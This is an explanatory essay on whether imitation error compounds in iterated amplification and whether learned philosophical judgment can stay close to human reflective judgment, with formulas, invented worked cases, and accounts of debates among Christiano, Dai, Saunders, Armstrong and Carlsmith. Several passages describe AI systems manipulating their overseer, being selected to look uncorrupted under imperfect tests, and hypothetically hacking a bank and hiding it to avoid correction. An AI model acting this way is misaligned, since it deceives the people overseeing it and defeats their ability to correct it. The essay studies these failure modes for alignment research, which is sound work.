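# Does imitation error compound in iterated amplification, and can philosophical judgment survive it?

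## What are amplification and distillation, and why would anyone use them for philosophy?

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that people cannot do or judge well without help. It was devised by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to build AI systems that try to do what people want). A person works on hard questions with the help of many copies of an AI model, and a new model learns to reproduce the answers. Copies of the new model then become the person's helpers, and the cycle repeats. The aim is a model that is far more capable than the person but keeps the person's values. Researchers disagree about whether such a model would still judge philosophical questions as people do, and much of the disagreement is about what happens to small copying errors over many cycles.

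### The loop

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarizing Christiano's scheme, motivates the method with a trade-off. Designers can give an AI a broad goal and reward it for results. It may then find strategies that no human would have thought of, but the goal as written will probably differ a little from what the designers care about, and a capable system pursuing a slightly wrong goal could do great damage. Or the designers can train the AI to imitate a human expert, which keeps it within the range of familiar human behaviour but also limits it to roughly the expert's level. Iterated amplification tries to exceed that level by having the model imitate something better than a lone expert.

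H is the person and A[n] is the model after n rounds. In the amplification step, H receives a question and gives parts of it to copies of A[n] to answer. The copies run fast and in any number, so H can consult many of them, keeping notes and combining their replies into an answer. Amplify(H, A[n]) is the whole system of person, copies and aids. It is slow and resource-intensive, but it should answer better than either H or A[n] alone.

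In the distillation step, a new model trains on the questions together with the answers that came out of Amplify(H, A[n]), until it can produce such answers directly, with no person and no consultation. In symbols:

A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

That completes one round. In the next round, H gets copies of A[n+1] as helpers. H is the same person in every round, and only the helpers change.

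The first model can be useless. If A[0] answers at random, H ignores it and works alone, so A[1] learns to imitate H on questions that H can answer unaided. H can then give A[1] the easy parts of slightly harder questions, A[2] learns to answer those questions, and so on. (The guest post's own example starts with an A[0] that already does a personal assistant's job almost as well as H, but one commenter reports that Christiano said he would probably correct that assumption.) Another commenter on *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* calculates how many people each model imitates if A[0] is a rock, H always consults two helpers, and every imitation is perfect. A[1] imitates one person, A[2] imitates a person with two one-person helpers, which makes three, and A[n] imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people, or 1,023 after ten rounds.

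The scheme most closely resembles AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without studying human games. Its neural network suggests moves, a search procedure uses those suggestions to look further ahead and choose better moves, and the network then trains to predict the search's choices. The search is the amplification step, and the training is the distillation step. Go has rules that determine who won, but *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) presents a version for questions that lack any such outside measure, and tests it on algorithmic puzzles with a hand-written program in the person's place. For such questions, the standard for a good answer is found only in how the person splits the question and weighs the replies, so the model has to learn that standard along with the skill.

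Their version contains a second imitator, H′, because a person cannot supply every training example. H′ learns from recorded sessions to predict which subquestion the person would ask next and what the person would finally conclude. It then takes the person's place when the system generates most of its training data. All the training runs in parallel, so the main model's target changes continuously, and the separate rounds of the formula are a simplification. Other versions replace imitation with a reward assigned by the amplified system. Imitation error arises most directly in the version where the model copies answers.

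### HCH

Christiano calls the limit of this process HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". Suppose a person has a machine that answers every question exactly as that person would answer it with access to the machine. The person is then consulting a copy of themselves, who consults further copies, without end. HCH is this whole imagined tree, which contains only people.

Hubinger's (2020) *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* states the link to training more formally. Amp(M) is the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M, and M is trained repeatedly to imitate Amp(M). Training stops changing M only when M already answers as Amp(M) would. HCH is this fixed point. Reaching it would take a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, which Hubinger says would require infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. A real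 system after n rounds corresponds at best to a tree n levels deep. Even a finite tree can be enormous. If each person works for one day and asks ten questions, a tree of ten levels holds about 1.1 billion days of work.

The fixed-point condition does not uniquely determine HCH. If H passes every question on unchanged, H returns whatever the machine returns, so any answer satisfies the condition even though nobody in the tree has worked on the question. To avoid this, people in the tree must ask questions that are in some sense smaller than the ones they received, so that someone near the bottom can answer without help.

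### Whether a copy of a person is that person

Suppose a machine scans a woman's brain in every relevant detail and runs the result on a computer. The copy remembers her childhood and is convinced that it is her. Would the copy be the same person? In *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013), Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, AI safety and decision theory, included questions like this, which arise when agents can be copied, among the problems that the builders of a powerful AI can already foresee.

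For a more practical case, the choice between two designs for a public transit system, Christiano and colleagues write out how H might divide the work. The designs' usefulness, cost and risks come first, and usefulness divides further, down to such matters as average speeds and waiting times. H could treat the copy question the same way:

- What do people mean by "the same person"?
  - When do they mean exact likeness, and when do they mean one and the same individual?
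- What do the main accounts of personal identity imply about the copy?
  - If a person is a living body, does the copy qualify?
  - If a person is a continuing chain of memories and character, does the copy continue it?
- Do variations on the case make trouble for these accounts?
  - What if the woman survives the scan and meets the copy?
  - What if the machine makes two copies?
- What hangs on the answer?
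  - Does the copy owe the woman's debts?
  - If the scan destroys her brain, does she have reason to fear it?

Copies of A[n] answer these questions separately. Suppose they reply as follows. The copy is not the woman on the bodily account, but it is on the memory account. Having two copies creates a problem for the memory account, because if each copy is the woman, the two copies must be the same person, yet one can be in Oslo and the other in Lima, learning different things. A legal system could decide the question of debts either way.

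H now has to combine the replies into an answer, and they don't determine which one. One person might conclude that the copy is not the woman, because the trouble with two copies seems to refute the memory account. Another might say that the copy is the woman as long as only one exists. A third might decide that identity matters less than whether her memories and plans continue. Christiano and colleagues point out that in the transit example, H must make value judgments when combining the subanswers, such as which risks to accept. Here H must judge how heavily a strange case should count against an otherwise attractive account. The split only has to produce a better answer than a single copy of A[n] would, since any improvement gives the next model something to learn.

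Distillation trains the model on the question and the final answer, without the intermediate steps, so the model may reach that answer by a quite different route from the one H took. In the next round, A[n+1] can answer the copy question in one step, and H can use the reply to help answer a larger question, such as whether a copy should inherit the original's right to vote.

### Philosophical competence and metaphilosophy

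In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai starts from the idea that philosophy is what people do when they face questions that are confusing or that they have no other established method for answering. The copy question fits this description. A better scanner would not settle it, and neither would a proof, because people disagree about which premises a proof may use.

Philosophical competence is the ability to reason well about questions of this kind. An AI system might have little of it despite being very capable in other areas. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Dai, discusses the possibility that the philosophical and strategic competence of leading AI systems will lag behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

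Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it go well or badly. In the comments on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai says he would consider it solved if people understood what they are doing when they "do philosophy" at least as well as they now understand what doing mathematics or science involves. He sees a precedent in how philosophers first tackled scientific problems one at a time and later studied scientific method itself, much as they studied logic for the sake of mathematics.

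Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), expects that AIs can't leave all this to philosophers, because they will face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them in time. Dai had reached a similar view in 2013 by considering an AI that would shape the whole long-run future. Such an AI would need to know which outcomes are valuable. That takes moral philosophy, which in turn depends on the philosophy of mind and theories of consciousness. The AI would also need sound decision theory and epistemology to avoid repeating the same mistakes forever.

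### Black box and white box

*Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* describes one way programmers could handle so many open problems: solve them all beforehand and code in the solutions. Dai calls this "normative AI". The programmers would have to decide whether the copy is the woman, and do the same for every other philosophical problem the system might meet, including those nobody has thought of yet.

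Under the black-box approach, builders leave the problems open and have the AI use the minds of human philosophers to work on them, so nobody on the project needs to understand how those philosophers think. The white-box approach requires builders to understand philosophical reasoning well enough to specify it as an algorithm, which the AI would then run on the copy question or anything else. Dai allows that a real design may mix the approaches.

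He was writing before Christiano proposed iterated amplification, but as an example of the black-box class he gave an earlier idea of Christiano's, indirect normativity (roughly, letting an AI's goal be whatever a simulated human would settle on after long reflection). Iterated amplification belongs in the same class because nobody has to explain how H weighs the trouble with two copies. H weighs it, and the model learns from the record to produce the same outcome. The subquestions reveal more of the reasoning than a bare verdict would, but whenever H picks a subquestion or balances the replies, the scheme relies on a judgment that nobody has reduced to a rule. The same is true at every level of the tree in HCH.

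This explains much of the method's appeal for philosophy. Ordinary training by reward needs a signal that distinguishes good answers from bad ones, and human judgment is the only such signal for the copy question. The white-box approach needs a theory of philosophical reasoning that nobody has. Iterated amplification has weaker requirements, namely people who can divide hard questions into easier ones and weigh the replies sensibly, and a training method that copies the results faithfully. According to *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, at least some people must also be capable enough that, with unlimited time, memory and equally able assistants, they could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could.

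Distillation can introduce imitation error, which is the difference between a distilled model's answer and the answer the amplified system would have given. Suppose that A[1] takes the problem of two copies a little less seriously than H does. H consults A[1] in the second round, so this departure can enter the answers A[2] learns from, and A[2] may add another of its own. Drift is the total departure from the chosen standard of human judgment after several rounds. If a Go program drifted towards worse play, it would start to lose games, and its builders would notice. But nobody has known answers against which to check A[20] on whether the digital copy is the woman, so its judgments could have moved far from H's without anyone being able to tell.

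## Which human judgment is the learned reasoner supposed to match?

Whether A[20] has drifted on the copy question depends on which human answer counts as the standard. It could be the answer H gives today, the answer H would reach after long reflection, or the answer HCH would give. These answers can differ, so a model can match one exactly and still be far from another.

### Three verdicts on one copy

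If we ask H this afternoon whether the scanned copy is the woman, H thinks about the two copies in Oslo and Lima, decides that they refute the memory account, and says no.

Now suppose H spends several years on the question, with books and colleagues who disagree, and gradually notices that identity only seemed important because it normally comes with continuing memories and plans. H concludes that "is it her?" was the wrong thing to worry about, since what matters about her does continue in the copy.

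In HCH, by contrast, the person at the top has one day and hands out the subquestions. Nobody in the tree spends years on the problem or grows more uneasy about it from month to month. When the reports on the bodily and memory accounts come back, the person at the top sees a neat way to combine them and answers that the copy is the woman as long as only one exists.

These verdicts are invented, but the definitions allow them. Anyone can get H's present answer by asking, but it is a poor standard because if A[20] corrected a mistake in H's reasoning, the correction would count as drift. A model with no drift would be no wiser than H is now, so amplification would have been pointless.

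The reflective answer is closer to what people want from a philosophical adviser, but nobody can observe it. It also isn't clear what "H after ten thousand years of thought" refers to, since a person who lived that long might go badly wrong along the way.

HCH is more definite. Christiano proposed it as the best way he knew to make "a human's enlightened judgment" precise, though he said it had plenty of problems. A commenter on his *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) pointed out one of them, that it has multiple fixed points.

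### Splitting the gap

It helps to treat the reflective answer as what people care about and HCH as the stand-in that training aims at. Take a fixed list of questions, and let d(X, Y) be the fraction of them on which X and Y give different verdicts. M is the learned model and R is H after long reflection. Then:

d(M, R) ≤ d(M, HCH) + d(HCH, R)

This is the triangle inequality. It holds because if M and R disagree on a question, HCH can't agree with both, so that question adds to at least one of the terms on the right.

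The term d(M, HCH) measures the imitation error left after all the rounds, during which it may grow. It also includes the error from using a tree with only n levels. The term d(HCH, R) measures the loss from breaking thought into pieces, which better copying does not reduce. Suppose that on 100 questions M differs from HCH on 3 and HCH differs from R on 20. Then M differs from R on between 17 and 23 questions. The number can be as low as 17 because a copying mistake can happen to give the reflective answer. With perfect copying, M differs from R on exactly 20.

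Nobody has measured d(HCH, R) for philosophical questions, and nobody could measure it directly, since neither HCH nor the reflective H is available to answer. Its value depends on how finely the tree divides the work. HCH could be a tree of people who each get a day or a tree of people who each see one short sentence, and there is no reason to expect both trees to reach the same philosophical conclusions.

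### Why the pieces might have to be small

Christiano wants small pieces for security reasons. In *Universality and security amplification*, he imagines many copies of himself working together. If one copy turns destructive at random, say on one day in a million, the others can outvote it. But if a clever argument for sabotaging the project convinces one copy, it will convince ten. He calls an input like this an attack. Security amplification is the problem of combining agents into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

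His proposal is to break up every query until nobody sees anything complex enough to contain an attack. To measure complexity, he imagines a procedure for picking queries at random. Half the time, it picks a random query and then takes one of the subqueries that would come up in answering it. If the procedure produces query Q with probability µ(Q), then the complexity of Q is:

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

Rare queries are therefore complex. A subquery is simpler than its parent if many different parents could have led to it. In Christiano's example, the subquery asks when some event happened, and its parent might ask whether the event caused the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. Suppose each query has 16 subqueries. The procedure moves to a subquery half the time and chooses among the 16, so a parent passes on 1/32 of its probability to each one. The subquery is then sure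 to be simpler if no single parent accounts for more than 1/32 of the total probability of its possible parents. This amounts to discarding about 5 bits of information about where the subquery came from. Christiano says this can't be the right definition and expects to find a better one.

The copy question illustrates the condition's effect. "What if the machine makes two copies?" almost reveals its parent question. "Can one thing be identical with two?" is much safer, because it might come from a discussion of dividing amoebas or a company that splits in half. But the person who answers it no longer knows that it concerns a woman who may have reason to fear the scanner.

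Christiano also estimates how small the pieces need to be. One person writing a query every 30 seconds, full time, produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce two million. He suspects that with a little effort, selecting promising queries would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. So a team could realistically check whether 10⁸ random queries contain an attack. He feels "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ queries and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰, and doesn't know where in between the attacks would start.

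William Saunders, who took part in these discussions, calculated in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) that the range from 10⁸ to 10³⁰ corresponds to roughly 10 to 38 words of typical English. The question about one thing being identical with two fits easily. A paragraph explaining why two copies are a problem for the memory account doesn't fit, even at the unsafe upper end. People in the tree may pass longer material along, but they can't read it. Saunders adds that with so few possible inputs, someone could record H's response to each one and replace H with a lookup table.

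### Dai's argument

Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) starts with the example of translation. A fluent translator can translate a sentence without being able to explain how, but can use the relevant knowledge only when reading the whole sentence. If ten people each get two words, none of them can use it. Christiano accepts this loss, saying that after enough amplification the agent may know no French and have nothing better to offer than advice to consult a dictionary. In effect, the scheme replaces H with an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the most common queries.

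Dai worries that the same thing would happen to abilities that matter much more. When he tries to work out how he helps someone, he finds that he builds a model of the person, uses it to interpret the request, and then balances the request against the person's values and the need to keep them in control. He can't state the rules for any of this. An overseer who saw only fragments would take requests too literally and often wouldn't notice that they were ambiguous.

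Weighing the trouble with two copies against the appeal of the memory account seems to take the same sort of ability. H can do it, but only by thinking about both at once. In the comments, Dai raises a version of this worry about philosophy in general. People may come to understand their values better through changes in the brain that nobody can put into words, and an AI built from small explicit steps might never learn to do the same.

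If H instead works with large pieces and reads everything, H is exposed to whatever a long text can contain, including what Saunders lists as misleading philosophical arguments and blackmail. A corrupted copy of H can also corrupt other copies. Protecting H is especially hard to define in philosophy. If a ten-page argument changes H's mind about personal identity, that might be corruption, or it might be what reflection is supposed to do. A filter that blocked every long, persuasive argument would also block the good ones.

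As a solution, Christiano suggests that the system learn what it lacks from outside sources, such as texts or human experts. Dai objects that if the small-piece agents contribute little besides literal-minded execution, it's unclear why anyone would use them instead of training a model on those sources directly. He also argues that an outside expert presents the same choice as H does, since the system has to consult the expert either in large pieces, which could corrupt the expert, or in small ones, which leave out much of what the expert knows. He sees no clear way to learn corrigibility safely.

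Using small pieces may not provide the security that motivates it. In a comment on Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* (2018), eric_langlois argued that even if no individual in the tree can be corrupted, the tree as a whole can probably carry out arbitrary computations. A carefully built input could then run on the group like a program, without any member seeing anything suspicious. Saunders added that people who see only fragments may find it harder to detect such an input.

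Saunders no longer thinks "AI learns to reason from humans" accurately describes the small-piece version. People would have to work out explicitly how to reason, and the AI would learn from that. He says one of the hard problems to solve before starting is understanding metaphilosophy well enough to implement it with lookup-table overseers. That is very close to the white-box approach, and it gives up most of what made iterated amplification attractive for philosophy.

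### Christiano's replies

Part of the disagreement was about the word "corrigible". Dai had assumed that a corrigible AI must understand its user about as well as a typical person would. Christiano meant something weaker, an AI that helps and stays open to correction as best it can. They discussed an AI that, when its user asks it to make money, hacks into a bank undetectably because it doesn't know that the user would object. Christiano considered this a failure of competence. The AI would be incorrigible if it had hidden the hack to avoid being corrected. Corrigibility in his sense is about what the AI is trying to do, so it doesn't shrink d(HCH, R). An AI that sincerely wants to help will still answer questions about personal identity badly if it understands the subject badly.

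Christiano hopes to find a small "core" of reasoning that stays safe under amplification and gets better as it grows, including at modelling users and detecting ambiguity. He isn't optimistic about finding a core that is good at these things from the start. Dai asked him to try the method on a subtly ambiguous sentence saying that "some of the undisciplined children" in a man's class were unable to sit still for long. Christiano sketched a process that splits the sentence in two, lists the plausible meanings of each part, and then checks which combinations make sense. This yields one reading. He said that finding the other reading Dai had in mind would take a much deeper tree of subquestions, possibly with a search through a very large database of usage. The example is some evidence that small pieces can recover tacit knowledge in principle, but it involves an everyday sentence rather than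 a philosophical question, and it doesn't show how much work the method would take.

Dai also asked why, if people will act as "human transistors", nobody writes the algorithm down and runs it on a computer. Christiano replied that amplification could make an impractically slow algorithm competitive, and that even a person limited to small inputs can do far more than hand-written rules.

Christiano and Dai came closest to philosophy when they discussed how the system would represent what people value. Christiano expected it to improvise at first, as people do, and to make its ideas more formal over time. He thought it wouldn't have to settle every deep question, because it could admit ignorance or delegate to some other process. He was willing to accept moral progress slowing relative to other kinds of progress because nobody can automate it. Dai answered that the system would need some metaphilosophical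 competence to realize that it should admit ignorance. Christiano agreed that recognizing one's own errors may be hard, but saw no reason to predict a simple systematic error such as overconfidence. Dai's argument is stronger on the copy question, because HCH's neat answer doesn't look like ignorance to anyone in the tree, so nobody has a reason to delegate the question.

Christiano conceded that even a good core would leave an important question unsolved: "Can we avoid value drift over the process of deliberation?" Such drift is as much a problem for R as for M, since H might also drift over years of thinking.

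The discussion ended without a resolution. Dai added a note to his post saying that he and Christiano use "corrigibility" differently. Christiano called the post a reasonable but not decisive objection to his best guess about how amplification could work. He had earlier offered at least $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. The first obstacle he listed was that important parts of cognition might be too big to learn safely from a human but also impossible to decompose safely. He awarded $5,000 to Dai's post and the surrounding discussion.

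Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime AI alignment researcher, objected more broadly in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that he couldn't see any consistent setting of all the variables that would make the whole scheme work. One such variable is the size of the pieces a task is broken into. Christiano hoped that experiments on breaking down complex tasks would help settle the matter, but Dai suspected that clear results would take far more amplification than a small project could manage.

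### Human-like or correct

All this assumes that H's reflective judgment should be the standard. Carlsmith gives a reason to think it should. He uses "human-like philosophy" for the kind of philosophy humans would endorse on reflection, and he avoids calling it "correct" to leave open whether there is a correct way to do it. Much of philosophy extends concepts from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. Philosophers propose a principle, test it against judgments about cases, and revise both until the principle and the judgments agree, a state called reflective equilibrium. But what people have said and done so far may not determine how a concept should be extended.

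People learned the concept of honesty, for example, from dealing with others about as capable as themselves. An AI might be able to predict a listener's reaction to every true sentence it could say, and choose the ones that lead the listener to the conclusion it prefers. Everything people have said about honesty so far seems compatible both with calling this dishonest and with denying that it is. If no fact makes either answer right, people may still care a great deal about which one an AI adopts, because one of them continues the concept the way they would. In that case, departing from what they would endorse is itself the error, rather than a sign of some other error.

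Carlsmith doesn't think the match has to be exact. An AI with a slightly inhuman concept of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", and a slightly inhuman way of extending it could still behave honestly in the cases that matter, just as two people with somewhat different ideas of honesty can. But small differences matter most in edge cases, and he worries especially about manipulation, because people will still be working out what counts as manipulation while relying on AIs that could manipulate them. The measure d, as defined above, doesn't capture which differences matter, since two models could each depart from R on 5 questions out of 100, one on questions like whether a hot dog is a sandwich and the other on when it is acceptable to steer someone's beliefs.

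R is also not fully specified. Different people may reflect in different ways, and Carlsmith treats "whose version of philosophy?" like the question of whom an AI should be aligned to, without settling either. He also points out that an AI may be able to tell that a person's answer would depend on how it presents the question. H might reach one verdict starting from the copies in Oslo and Lima, and another starting from a single copy who comes home to her children. Someone has to choose how H reflects before there is a reflective verdict to match.

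On the opposing view, philosophy has right answers and people already know some of them. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* argues that whatever enables humans to have philosophical knowledge can plausibly be mimicked, and that AI philosophy could move fast because it doesn't need to interact with the physical world. If this view is right, some departures from human judgment would be improvements. Suppose it is true that the copy is the woman as long as only one exists. Then HCH got the right answer and H, after years of reflection, got the wrong one. Their disagreement was no loss, and a model that copied R perfectly would have copied the mistake.

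A reader responding to Forethought objected that the right ways of reasoning may differ between domains where people can verify answers and domains where they can't. The reader quotes a reply that the proposal under discussion gets about as close to the right answers as anyone can. That may be true, but it doesn't help anyone tell an improvement from a mistake.

People who believe in right answers still need something like R to check A[20]'s conclusions. If A[20] rejects H's view of the copy, the obvious check is to let H hear the argument, think about it for a long time, and see whether H comes to agree (assuming the argument isn't itself a form of manipulation). If H has heard everything and still disagrees, who is wrong depends on whether there is a fact of the matter. If there isn't, H's considered judgment is the only standard, so A[20] is wrong. But if there is a fact, H may be wrong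 instead, and people who rely on H's judgment would have no way to tell.

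## How do small imitation errors grow from round to round?

Each round of copying can move a model further from the standard, whatever kind of human judgment people choose for it. In Christiano's example, a person reaches an answer by relying on ten decisions from a model. Each decision has a 1% chance of being bad, and one bad decision spoils the answer. If the decisions fail independently, the answer is bad with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

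Suppose a new model is trained to give such answers, and the person relies on ten of its decisions. Even if the training copies the answers perfectly, the person's next answer is bad with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 63%. After one more round, the probability exceeds 99.99%.

### A formula for the growth

Let e[n] be the error of A[n], compared with the answer the same tree of people and questions would give if every copy were exact. Each round adds a fresh imitation error δ and carries over some multiple k of the error that was already there:

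e[n+1] = k·e[n] + δ

If there is no error at the start, the total after n rounds is:

e[n] = δ(1 − kⁿ)/(1 − k)

For k = 1 this becomes nδ. Real errors won't follow such a neat rule, since k and δ will vary between questions and between rounds, and a probability can't rise above 1. But the formula makes it clear how much depends on k. With δ = 0.01, the totals are:

| k | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | In the long run |
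| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 0.061 | 0.159 | 0.573 | grows ever faster |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.200 | grows by 0.01 a round |
| 0.8 | 0.034 | 0.045 | 0.049 | stops at 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.020 | stops at 0.02 |

If k is above 1, old errors grow even when the new copies are perfect, and the total grows exponentially. If k is 1, old errors stay the same size and each round adds another δ. If k is below 1, old errors fade, and the total approaches a ceiling of δ/(1 − k), where each round adds as much error as fades.

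More accurate copying lowers δ, and halving δ halves every number in the table. This helps when the error has a ceiling, but it helps little when k is 1.1, because the error still reaches its old 20-round level six or seven rounds later.

### What sets k

In Christiano's example k is close to 10, because the answer needs all ten decisions to be right. If H relies on m subanswers but catches a fraction c of the bad ones, k falls to roughly m(1 − c). To get k below 1, H must catch more than 90% of the errors with ten subanswers, and more than 99% with a hundred.

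Often a subanswer leans slightly too far in one direction, rather than being simply good or bad. Then k depends on how much of the final judgment H makes without relying on the subanswers. H's own contribution doesn't change when the helpers are slightly off, so only the rest of the answer can inherit their error. If H does a fifth of the weighing and takes the other four fifths from the subanswers, k is 0.8.

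Some versions of the scheme leave H less room for this. When H sees only small pieces, H can't notice that the overall balance has shifted. In the version where H′ stands in for H, H's judgment affects the result only to the extent that H′ predicts it correctly.

The model's error may also affect H's own contribution. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, imagines in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* a late round in which H can't understand the problem without help and depends on copies of A[N] for summaries and predictions. The copies could push H towards almost any decision by choosing how to phrase a summary. A bias they all shared would be enough, even if none of them lied or conspired. If H asks A[n] how seriously to take an intuition, the model's error also enters the part of the judgment that H makes afresh, and k moves back towards 1.

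A commenter on *Prize for probable problems* contrasts this with AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learns in the same way as AlphaGo Zero. The closest thing to H in AlphaZero is the calculation that determines who has won, which uses the whole board, is always correct and doesn't depend on the network's output. Philosophical judgment has none of these properties. The commenter suggests removing some of them from AlphaZero to test whether training becomes unstable.

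### Random and systematic errors

The direction of the errors also matters. Suppose k is 1 and each round shifts a model's judgment by 0.01. If the shifts are independent and equally likely to go either way, many cancel. Their variances add, so the typical total grows with the square root of the number of rounds. It is 0.01 × √20, or about 0.045, after 20 rounds and 0.10 after 100. If every shift goes the same way, the total is 0.20 after 20 rounds and 1.00 after 100.

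Both kinds of error level off when k is below 1. At k = 0.8, random shifts add up to a typical error of about 0.017, compared with 0.05 for shifts in a constant direction.

Errors can cancel in this way only if they can go in opposite directions, such as giving one consideration too much or too little weight. Outright failures, like those in Christiano's example, don't cancel, because a second bad decision rarely repairs the first.

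The errors may be systematic, because every round uses the same training method on similar material. If the method gets something slightly wrong in the first round, it will probably make the same mistake in later rounds. Dai's worry about tacit knowledge suggests one possible direction. Written answers may record the principles H cites better than the hunches H can't explain, in which case each model would rely on principles a little more than the system it copied. This is a guess, and the size of any effect is unknown. A vote among copies of a model would help with random errors, but it can't remove a bias they all share.

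### How a verdict could flip unnoticed

The following case is invented, including its numbers. H gives principles and intuitions equal weight. On the question of whether the scanned copy is the woman, H's principles favour yes with a strength of 2, because the copy continues her memories and character. H's intuitions favour no with a strength of 3, because one person can't be in Oslo and Lima at once. If w is the weight on principles, the balance is:

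2w − 3(1 − w) = 5w − 3

The balance is positive only when w is above 0.60. H's own weight is 0.50, which gives a balance of −0.5, so H says the copy is not the woman.

Suppose each distillation moves w by 0.01 towards principles and k is 1, so nothing corrects the drift. A[10] puts a weight of 0.60 on principles, which makes the two sides equal, and it still gives H's verdict, but only just. A[11] puts 0.61 on principles, which makes the balance +0.05, so it answers that the copy is the woman.

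A[11] differs from A[10] exactly as much as A[2] differs from A[1], and a test that compared each model with its predecessor and allowed shifts of up to 0.02 would pass every model. The answers would also look stable from one round to the next. If 100 questions have their tipping points spread evenly between 0 and 1, each round changes about one verdict. After 20 rounds, the model's verdicts differ from those H's way of weighing would give on about 20 questions.

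If, in the same case, H does a fifth of the weighing afresh in each round, then k = 0.8. The total shift is 0.010 after one round, 0.018 after two and 0.024 after three, and it never exceeds 0.05, so the weight on principles stays below 0.55. Even at 0.55 the balance would be −0.25, so the verdict stays the same however many rounds follow.

The result is sensitive to the exact value of k. At k = 0.9, the weight approaches 0.60 but never passes it. At k = 0.92, the verdict flips in round 20. Nobody has measured k for philosophical questions, let alone precisely enough to distinguish these cases. A ceiling on the weight also doesn't prevent a flip when the starting weight is close to the tipping point. If the tipping point is 0.52, the verdict flips in round 3 whether k is 1 or 0.8.

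### Unfamiliar questions

So far we have assumed that δ is the same in every round. But models copy less accurately on questions unlike the ones they trained on, and an earlier error can lead to such questions.

This is a well-known problem in imitation learning, which trains programs to copy an expert's actions. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the harm from errors can grow with the square of the task's length. One of the paper's test tasks was a racing game. If a program learns to steer only from an expert's good laps, its training examples may not include a car halfway off the track. After one bad turn it then has no example to follow, so its next turn is likely to be worse.

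*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on how much these errors can compound. If the learner departs from the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, and the loss is at most 1 per step, then over T steps the learner's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. One factor of T arises because a longer task gives the learner more chances to make a mistake, and the other because a mistake can raise the loss on every remaining step.

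They also cite an example in which the damage does grow this way. Each output in a sequence depends on the one before, so a slip makes the later outputs wrong until another slip cancels it. With 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, their formula gives about 1.9 expected mistakes, compared with 0.2 if slips did not affect later outputs.

Their remedy is a method called DAgger. The learner performs the task itself, the expert says what they would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains again on all the examples collected. The extra cost is then about uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to later costs if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the extra cost can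 again grow with the square of T. In this respect u is much like k.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can beat quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can question the expert. Later work improves on this by assuming that the expert follows one rule throughout. Every step of a demonstration is then evidence about that rule, and with suitable training the chance of making a mistake somewhere need not increase with the length of the task, T. A mistake can still spoil the rest of the task, but the resulting loss then grows in proportion to T rather than T². This is somewhat encouraging for iterated amplification, to the extent that H judges by the same standards in every case.

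T isn't the number of rounds, however. The closest equivalent is a chain of questions in which each depends on the previous reply. Suppose A[n] wrongly reports that the memory account has no trouble with two copies. H might then ask whether the woman in Oslo owes money that she borrowed in Lima the same morning, a question that would hardly have come up in training. If earlier errors increase the fresh error by c·e[n] in this way, the recursion becomes:

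e[n+1] = (k + c)·e[n] + δ

With k = 0.8 and c = 0.2, the ceiling disappears, and errors add up as they do at k = 1.

Christiano plans to keep training on the questions the system actually generates, which is close to what DAgger does. He acknowledges that this ensures good performance only on average over a long run of questions, and that a model could do very badly after deployment until someone corrects it. The expert in the racing game can steer without the learner's help, but on hard philosophical questions H has to work out corrections with the help of copies of the model that may need correcting.

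### Armstrong's objection

Armstrong objects to the idea that each round "preserves alignment". He has no real objection to distillation, although he notes that it may introduce small errors. Many weak systems are safe partly because they have little power. A spam filter, for example, can't control who sends or receives messages. Designers could probably ensure that A[n+1] still behaves well on A[n]'s tasks with A[n]'s options. But they want A[n+1] so they can give it larger tasks and more options, and its good behavior under the old conditions is weak evidence of how it will handle those.

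Armstrong also describes how ordinary use could make models manipulative. H asks several copies of A[n] for a plan, each with a different random starting point, and stops as soon as one produces a plan H likes. Distillation then favours whatever produces acceptable plans fastest. He thinks a few more levels of this could make A[n+4] extremely good at manipulating H, though nobody intended it. Testing for corrupted models doesn't necessarily help, because unless the test is perfect, it gradually selects for models that are good at looking uncorrupted.

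This can easily happen with human values. H may care about friendship without having defined it in detail, and Armstrong expects the process to fill such gaps more or less at random. A model might then promote an empty ritual that fits everything H said about friendship.

He describes the scheme as "a random walk in the space of minds", with imperfect local criteria guiding each step. His example suggests that the drift would be faster than in a random walk, where it grows with the square root of the number of rounds. If H keeps selecting for agreeable plans, the steps share a direction and the drift grows more nearly in proportion to the number of rounds.

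Armstrong is more hopeful about stopping early. A system that amplified human abilities only moderately, up to about A[10], might help people work out what they value, and they could then use the result to build something more powerful. In the invented case, A[10] is the last model that agrees with H about the copy, but its builders would have had no way to know they should stop there.

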